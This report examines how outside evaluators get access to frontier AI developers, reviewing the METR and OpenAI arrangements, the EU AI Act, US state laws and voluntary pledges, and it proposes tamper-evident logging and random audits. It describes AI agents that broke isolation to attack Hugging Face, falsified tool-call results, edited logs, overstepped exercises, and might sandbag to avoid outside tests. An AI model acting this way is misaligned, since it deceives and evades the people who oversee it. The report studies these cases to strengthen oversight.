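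One measure behind this estimate was Anthropic's version of a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

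METR settled on about two when one calculation gave 1.4, but readers can't see most of what else it considered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. They would have lost little from the redactions if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

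The study's terms allowed broader redactions than the "narrow" ones in Anthropic's October arrangement. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so about nine of their eleven weeks came before the October announcement. The study is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic's redactions will be narrow in future, although it shows how much a company can remove without having a veto.

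METR used its right to disclose the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it described the other important redactions in the text. This resembles the START requirement that a tester list the gaps in a recording, but METR's list is less precise because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

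METR reports that Anthropic redacted the confidential material because it could help other AI developers move faster. The company gave the same reason to Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, who had asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland broadly agreed with METR's findings and called them serious. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

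The reason is plausible. Details of how Anthropic uses computing power, or which uses of AI save the most time, could help a competitor catch up and speed up the race that makes people worry about these findings. But this is mainly an argument against publication. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of public view and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic could still object that more readers mean more chances of a leak, but this objection is weaker for a legislature, which has no AI models to improve, than for another developer.

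Keeping information from rivals also conflicts with the view that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argued for this view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), on the grounds that the science of these risks is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's verdict alone. She wrote that publishing evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety practices, scientists with different incentives join the debate, and outsiders judge whether the evaluator did a good job. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable.

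Anthropic wanted to avoid the first of those benefits, at least for this subject. A description of how AI speeds up research helps competitors build stronger models, whereas a description of how well a monitor works helps them make their models safer. Cotra's other two benefits do not depend on competitors seeing anything, so outside scientists under confidentiality agreements could provide part of them by checking METR's reasoning against the full evidence and publishing whether they agreed.

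Access to private material did let METR correct the public account. In its second report that day, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

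In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Only people with access to the private version of Anthropic's report could have known how close the company's estimate was to that threshold.

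### Altman's promise and OpenAI's pilots

Critics say, correctly, that OpenAI's November agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees, and wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but noted that the company presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise.

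Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that mattered most. OpenAI added that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's agreement offers some support for this, as it includes plans for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

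Ahmad's defence is fairly good for some claims. Apollo's agreement covers the kinds of records needed to check that training did not reward deception. But OpenAI provides "selected" models and checkpoints, so Apollo may be able to show that the claim is false for some of them but not that it is true for the rest. Reading Slack would add little to a test of a particular checkpoint, but it would help more with discovering that somebody had left an important checkpoint off the list.

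Goodfire's role is different enough that it probably should not count towards the promise. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. The work may make those models safer, but it does not give the public an independent check on them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

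### How independent is METR?

Several of these arrangements depend on METR, so it matters whether METR can be a real check on the companies it studies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a real check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

The evidence for the first complaint is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, METR might have to withdraw from some of its work on Anthropic.

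*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May it rejected the company's argument, and in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it announced that the company had removed most of the key evidence. Gyges was writing in September, before the November announcement. These disagreements are good evidence that METR does not simply repeat what Anthropic tells it, but weaker evidence that friendship never softens its judgements. Rules on conflicts of interest exist because outsiders cannot see the criticisms that a friendly auditor decides not to make.

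The complaint about staffing also has some merit, because METR's acceleration study used the equivalent of two and a half people at a large company. The six people with employee-like access are an improvement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and the ability to repeat their tests matter as well as access.

Gyges's argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the state, whereas METR's come from an agreement with Anthropic. If METR lost its access, it could embarrass Anthropic by saying so publicly, but it could not force Anthropic to restore it.

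Developers sometimes refuse access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The UK AI Security Institute did test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but that also required Anthropic's consent.

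## What do laws and public pledges oblige developers to grant?

An evaluator whose access depends on a contract can lose it when the developer ends the contract, whereas a law can require access without the developer's agreement. The European Union has such a law, but it gives the right of access only to the European Commission and the experts it appoints. State laws in the US mostly require developers to publish information, although Illinois will also require audits. The two best-known pledges of autumn 2026 are not legally binding.

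### What the EU Code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the developers of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The article does not mention outside evaluators, and the act's preamble allows internal or independent testing.

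The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may also show compliance in other ways. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

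Signatories promise that both their own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test a model. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk they are testing for, adequate security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

In return, the developer gives them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The Code applies the same standard to outside evaluators as to the developer's own test teams:

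- **Access:** activations, gradients, token probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, all "as appropriate"
- **Information:** the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results, again as appropriate
- **Time:** at least 20 business days for most tests
- **Resources:** enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

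This list includes white-box access, which Charnock and colleagues put in their highest level, but the words "as appropriate" let a developer grant much less. Charnock and colleagues say the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. Its glossary narrows the term a little, defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer that refuses to share activations therefore has to argue that the evaluation doesn't need them, and inconvenience is not a sufficient reason. However, the developer makes that judgement first, and the Code gives the evaluator no way to appeal.

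The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can review the judgement later. Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the office a report that describes the access it gave evaluators, and it has to keep the underlying documentation for ten years after release. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice is an improvement on New START, which let each side pick the launches it shared, but five samples are very few. Suppose that a model does something alarming in 1% of its test runs. The chance that five random transcripts all miss it is:

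0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

With 300 transcripts, the chance falls to about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it still has to trust the developer to draw them at random.

### When a developer can do without outsiders

The Code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add to the risk, and the developer must know of no other differences that would make it more dangerous.

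This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship model usually won't qualify, because it will score higher than its predecessor. But a model that sandbags, or deliberately scores low, could qualify, since its low score would help exempt it from the outside tests that might expose the sandbagging. Under the Code, developers should minimise the risk of sandbagging in their tests, but each developer judges whether it has succeeded.

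A signatory may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people are qualified to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, so some such exemption is probably necessary. But a developer that wanted no outside evaluators could set terms that few would accept, and then report that it had found none.

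After release, signatories also promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes the chain of thought where available. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies to this promise, which does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

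### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission access that does not depend on the Code. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must draw up and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself if those documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

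The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists what the Commission can ask for, including the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is more than OpenAI gave Transluce.

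The regulation also deals with two problems from the missile treaties. Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission does not have to prove that the developer meant to obstruct it, just as START did not require proof of intent. The Commission must still show that the constraint mattered, but it can explain why without revealing secret listening posts.

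The other problem was that a request for data can reveal what the asker already knows. The Commission can order a developer to stop logging the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. The developer then cannot study the questions and prepare the model for them next time. It also cannot check the sessions for misuse, but that is less of a worry when the evaluator is a public authority.

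The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could be awkward for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, whose experience comes largely from agreements with developers. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. Experts have to keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn little from their work.

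According to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, a request for access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims and state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for refusal. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce a request, so the Commission could use this power without outsiders knowing.

### Fines, and the case of X

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer risks this fine if it refuses to provide documents or access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

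The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. If it wants to keep material confidential during the case, the Commission can require it to justify the claim for each document and describe each piece of redacted information. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Anthropic did not have to meet a comparable requirement when it redacted METR's report.

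In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence shows a breach. It can keep a model off the market, which may worry a developer more than a fine because a delay could lose it customers as well as money.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing outside researchers. This separate law gives eligible researchers access to the public data of very large platforms. The Commission found that X's terms of service barred these researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and poor advertising archive. X has challenged the decision in court.

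The Commission could base the data-access part of its case on X's terms and how X handled applications. Unlike the United States in the dispute over Soviet encryption, the Commission did not have to show what the missing data would have revealed. A clear duty to give access is much easier to enforce than a duty not to cause harm by hiding something.

But the precedent also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach a decision. AI developers can release several models in that time, so a fine for withholding a checkpoint might come long after people had stopped using the model. The researchers in that case also wanted public posts, which are much less sensitive than model weights or training records. And the Digital Services Act gives rights to researchers themselves, while an AI evaluator whom a developer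 turns away cannot invoke Article 92 of the AI Act and has to rely on the Commission to do so.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outside evaluators no right of access. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by disclosing that.

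SB 53 allows companies to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention rule covers only the redacted information, not test transcripts in general.

The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models or how the company manages that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

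This rule could apply to the earlier example of a developer that cites a low test score as proof that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer knew that its safeguards had caused the low score, the statement would probably be misleading. If it had never tested the model without safeguards, it could more easily claim good faith, though the attorney general could answer that its confidence was unreasonable. Either way, the case would depend on internal records that the developer might not have kept.

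New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act relies on disclosure and does not require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models.

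Illinois goes furthest of the three. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Large developers will then have to give at least an outside auditor some access, though that is not the same as giving researchers open access.

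The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors see. An auditor who reads only a company's published framework and test results can check whether the documents are consistent, but not whether staff followed the framework. Checking that would take something like Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 audit, with sampled logs and staff interviews, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford.

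### Government testing by agreement

The US and British governments rely on developers' consent, not a legal duty, for their own tests of frontier models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Because testing by Britain's AISI is also voluntary, Anthropic was able to decline a test in September 2026.

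Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They can use classified knowledge about weapons, and developers may trust them more with sensitive models. But a government that relies on developers' goodwill has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if its findings are harsh. Some governments want to change this. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

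### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

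In the third layer, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company will "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides how they are intended to operate. If it designs a monitor to check one conversation in a thousand, and the monitor does so reliably, the auditor could report that it works as intended. The auditor might also criticise the design, but the wording does not require it.

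The four layers also let the company choose its auditor and do not specify what the auditor can see. The findings go to the board committee and need not be published. OpenAI nonetheless presented its November agreements with embedded evaluators as a way of fulfilling the accord, so the pledge may have encouraged some access.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

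The Paris Call of 9 November has more signatories but weaker wording on evaluators. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord but are not on this list.

Developers who signed the Paris Call promise to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second condition matters most because it lets a developer argue that it keeps the promise by carrying on as before.

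In a stronger passage, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This could matter if those authorities adopt demanding standards, but the text creates no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the promise. The French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, that the text lacks means of enforcement.

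Critics can still quote these pledges when a company refuses access, as Reagan quoted the Soviet promise to observe SALT II. But the rule Reagan accused the Soviets of breaking at least defined what it covered. A company accused of breaking the Paris Call can reply that access was not appropriate.

### Protection for uninvited evaluators

People can also test a released model without a special agreement, but the developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and its systems may suspend the account of anyone who tries. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit if they publish their results.

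In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing weaknesses responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not suspend these researchers' accounts. This is difficult because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers, so that developers would not choose who evaluates them.

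Signatories to the EU Code promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against outside evaluators of released models for their tests or publications. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The promise appears among the rules for evaluators the developer selected, so it is doubtful whether it protects an uninvited researcher.

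A safe harbour protects evaluators who use the access they already have, but it does not give them any further access. The SALT promise not to interfere with national technical means had the same limit.

### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Kind of duty | Who gets the information or access | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Disclose, give access, keep records, not obstruct | The AI Office; evaluators whom the developer selects | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
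| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Disclose, give access, not obstruct | The Commission and its experts | Law, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Digital Services Act, as applied to X | Give access, not obstruct | Eligible researchers, to public data | Law; X's €120 million fine was partly for this |
| California's SB 53 | Disclose, keep records | The public and state authorities | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
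| New York's RAISE Act | Disclose | The public and state authorities | Law from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclose, give access | The public; independent auditors | Law from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US and UK testing agreements | Give access | Government testers | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Give access | An auditor or evaluator whom the company chooses | None |
| Paris Call | Disclose, give access "where appropriate" | The public; qualified evaluators | None |
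| Safe harbour proposals | Not obstruct | Good-faith researchers | None unless a developer or legislature adopts them |

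## What must be logged, and how can an evaluator tell that nothing is missing?

Access to a developer's records doesn't help an evaluator if nobody recorded the relevant run. START addressed this problem by requiring the tester to take measurements on every flight and list any gaps in the recording. A similar rule for AI would have to specify what developers must log, and evaluators would need a way to check that the log is complete. Three outside investigators faced both problems at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

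### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let in two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could see during six days at OpenAI over three visits.

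They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and part of the agents' message board. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. To find out how much of the attack the transcripts covered, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack.

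OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then used a simple search to collect 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The agents in this larger collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part, so the investigators estimated that the collection covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

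On 28 July, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log all incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would establish what the agents did and why, whether training had rewarded it, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The access at OpenAI covered part of what METR had proposed:

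| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most of them slightly incomplete |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, because the agreement excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour |

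OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also lacked the times of individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. They estimated the times instead and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

Some records had disappeared for ordinary reasons. Resetting the software container in which an agent worked could erase recent activity from the transcript. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI deleted an earlier set of agents' messages around 4 July, after the agents had caused an outage. This was routine cleanup, done before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI should have copied the messages first, because they could have shown how the agents' habit of communicating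 had developed.

The agents also tampered with some records, because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts. They falsified the result of at least one tool call in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited log files they could access. These edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism.

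Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. A later exercise at OpenAI supports this. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring system and, according to METR, found new vulnerabilities.

Members of Congress complained about how little reached the public. The Office of Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that the company had failed to release the logs he had asked for. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Hawley said that OpenAI's report on the incident "redacted many important details". The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access. But the investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement,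 though, excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

### What the log should contain

A log should cover every test run, including runs that crashed, runs that staff stopped early and runs that produced an unwelcome score. AISI's count of 9 runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped its exercise is informative only because AISI also counted the other 34. The log should also cover AI agents that work inside the company and training runs in which a model uses tools. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the test. Software should create the entries automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether a run is important enough to record.

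| Item | What to record | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Run | An identifier, created before the run starts | Whether the developer repeated or abandoned tests |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the weights, the system prompt and the settings for generating text | Whether the developer tested the model it released |
| Raw reasoning | The complete chain of thought | Whether the model mentioned the test or planned to fail |
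| Tool calls | Each command and its result, recorded outside the agent's reach | What the model did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Safeguard settings | Which filters were on, and whether the model had refusal training | Whether refusals explain a low score |
| Grader | Its version and instructions, and every score it gave, including scores that staff later changed | Whether the model cheated, or staff rescored a run |
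| Times | The start, the end and the time of each action | The order of events, and agreement with other records |
| Gaps | What is missing, for how long and why | Whether losses follow a suspicious pattern |
| Documentation | The meaning of each field, the data formats and the software needed to replay a run | Whether the evaluator has read the log correctly |

The fingerprint of the weights is a short code calculated from all of them. Changing any weight changes the code, so an evaluator can check whether the tested and released models have the same weights without seeing them.

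The developer should also save the test environment, meaning the files, tools and network settings the model had. *Model Incrimination* describes a method for finding out whether a model had bad intentions when it did something alarming. Researchers read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the environment and see whether the behaviour changes as each explanation predicts. They need the second step because the chain of thought may not reflect the model's real reasons. They can't carry it out unless someone can rebuild the environment.

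Documentation serves the same purpose as interpretive data did under START. The investigators at OpenAI made a second visit partly to ask how the company had assembled its datasets. Some confusion is unavoidable when agents invent their own vocabulary. The investigators thought one recurring label in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

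### How long to keep it

Most of the log is useful for as long as people rely on the claims it supports. Evidence of an incident may also be in runs that looked unimportant at the time. On 8 May, OpenAI's agents first left files where other agents could find them. The outside investigation ended 100 days later, on 16 August. A developer that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the records from 8 May before the investigation ended.

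The EU Code's ten years for documentation and California's five years for redacted information offer a starting point for a schedule:

| Record | Suggested period |
|---|---|
| List of runs, settings, scores, times, gaps, fingerprints and documentation | Ten years after the model's release |
| Transcripts and environments of tests that support a safety claim, and the tested checkpoint | As long as anyone uses the model, plus five years |
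| Transcripts of other tests and of internal agents | One year |
| Anything connected with a serious incident | Until the investigation and any legal case have ended |

The last row requires the developer to suspend automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. The developer should also copy the affected systems before repairing them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and the investigators' copy of the board dated from 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. An earlier copy might have shown whether the messages had been altered.

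### How a hash chain reveals changes

A developer that keeps its own log can rewrite it. To make later changes visible, the logging software can link the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose that a developer runs a test of a dangerous skill three times, and the model scores 12, 81 and 15. For this example, the rule for calculating a fingerprint is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new score, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from zero. Later, someone changes the alarming 81 to 18:

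| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 81 | 7 × 12 + 81 = 165, remainder 68 | 18 | 7 × 12 + 18 = 102, remainder 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 × 68 + 15 = 491, remainder 6 | 15 | 7 × 5 + 15 = 50, remainder 50 |

If the evaluator received the final fingerprint, 6, on the day of the third run, it will notice that the altered log gives 50. It needs to store only that one number to protect all three entries. If it had received nothing, the developer could have recalculated the whole chain without anyone noticing. The developer must therefore send its latest fingerprint regularly, for example every hour. Evaluators should compare the fingerprints they receive with one another, in case the developer keeps different logs for different readers.

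With only 97 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find other scores that also end in 6. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which have so many possible fingerprints that finding two records with the same one is impractical. They also fingerprint the whole entry, including the transcript and the settings.

A hash chain cannot show that the developer entered every run. If the developer leaves out the run that scored 81, the log contains only the scores 12 and 15. The second fingerprint is then 7 × 12 + 15 = 99, with a remainder of 2. The evaluator receives a 2, which matches the log, so the check does not reveal the missing run.

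Creating each log entry before its run starts makes it harder to hide a run. If the evaluator already has a fingerprint of the log that covers this entry, the developer cannot drop the run after seeing the score without leaving an entry that has no result. But the developer could still run the test on machines that aren't connected to the logging software.

### Looking for runs that nobody entered

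To find missing runs, an evaluator needs a list of jobs kept for another purpose. Computing bills and the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, are good candidates. The evaluator draws jobs at random from that list and looks for each one in the log. The developer has to hand over the log's latest fingerprint before the draw. Otherwise, it could fill in missing entries once it knew which jobs the evaluator had chosen.

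If 5% of the runs are missing from the log, the chance that one random draw finds nothing wrong is 95%. The chance that 60 draws all find nothing wrong is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

If 5% of the runs are missing, an evaluator who makes 60 draws has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 1% are missing, the evaluator needs about 300 draws for the same chance, as with the random transcripts under the EU Code. As a rule of thumb, the number of draws needed is three divided by the missing share.

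| Share of runs missing | Chance that 60 draws find a gap | Chance that 300 draws find a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.03% (3 runs in 10,000) | 2% | 9% |

Random checks are good at exposing careless record-keeping, but as the bottom row shows, a developer that hides only its three worst runs will probably get away with it. If the scheduler and the log use the same identifiers, the evaluator can compare all 10,000 runs by computer and use random checks only to confirm that the entries are genuine. The evaluator can also check every job of a suspicious kind, such as those that loaded an unreleased model just before a safety report.

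Comparing the log with total computing time may not reveal missing tests. Suppose a developer is billed for 1,000,000 hours of chip time and its log accounts for 99% of them. The other 10,000 hours could be idle machines and crashed jobs, but they could also be 100 unlogged tests of 100 hours each.

How useful these checks are depends on who controls the other list. A developer that owns its data centres also controls the scheduler. A cloud company's bills are more independent but may show only how many machines the developer rented, not what it ran on them. The victim of an incident sometimes has records too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could look for each of them in OpenAI's transcripts.

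A failed match does not prove that a run is missing. When OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly, it traced six of the 15 messages about the attack to their source, where the investigators had traced three. A small sample also makes the share of traceable messages uncertain. Three out of 15 is 20%, but the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI's sample of about 300 narrowed this range to roughly 20% to 30%. An evaluator who cannot find a run should therefore tell the developer and allow time for an explanation, as under START when tapes were incomplete.

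### Did the stated model write this output?

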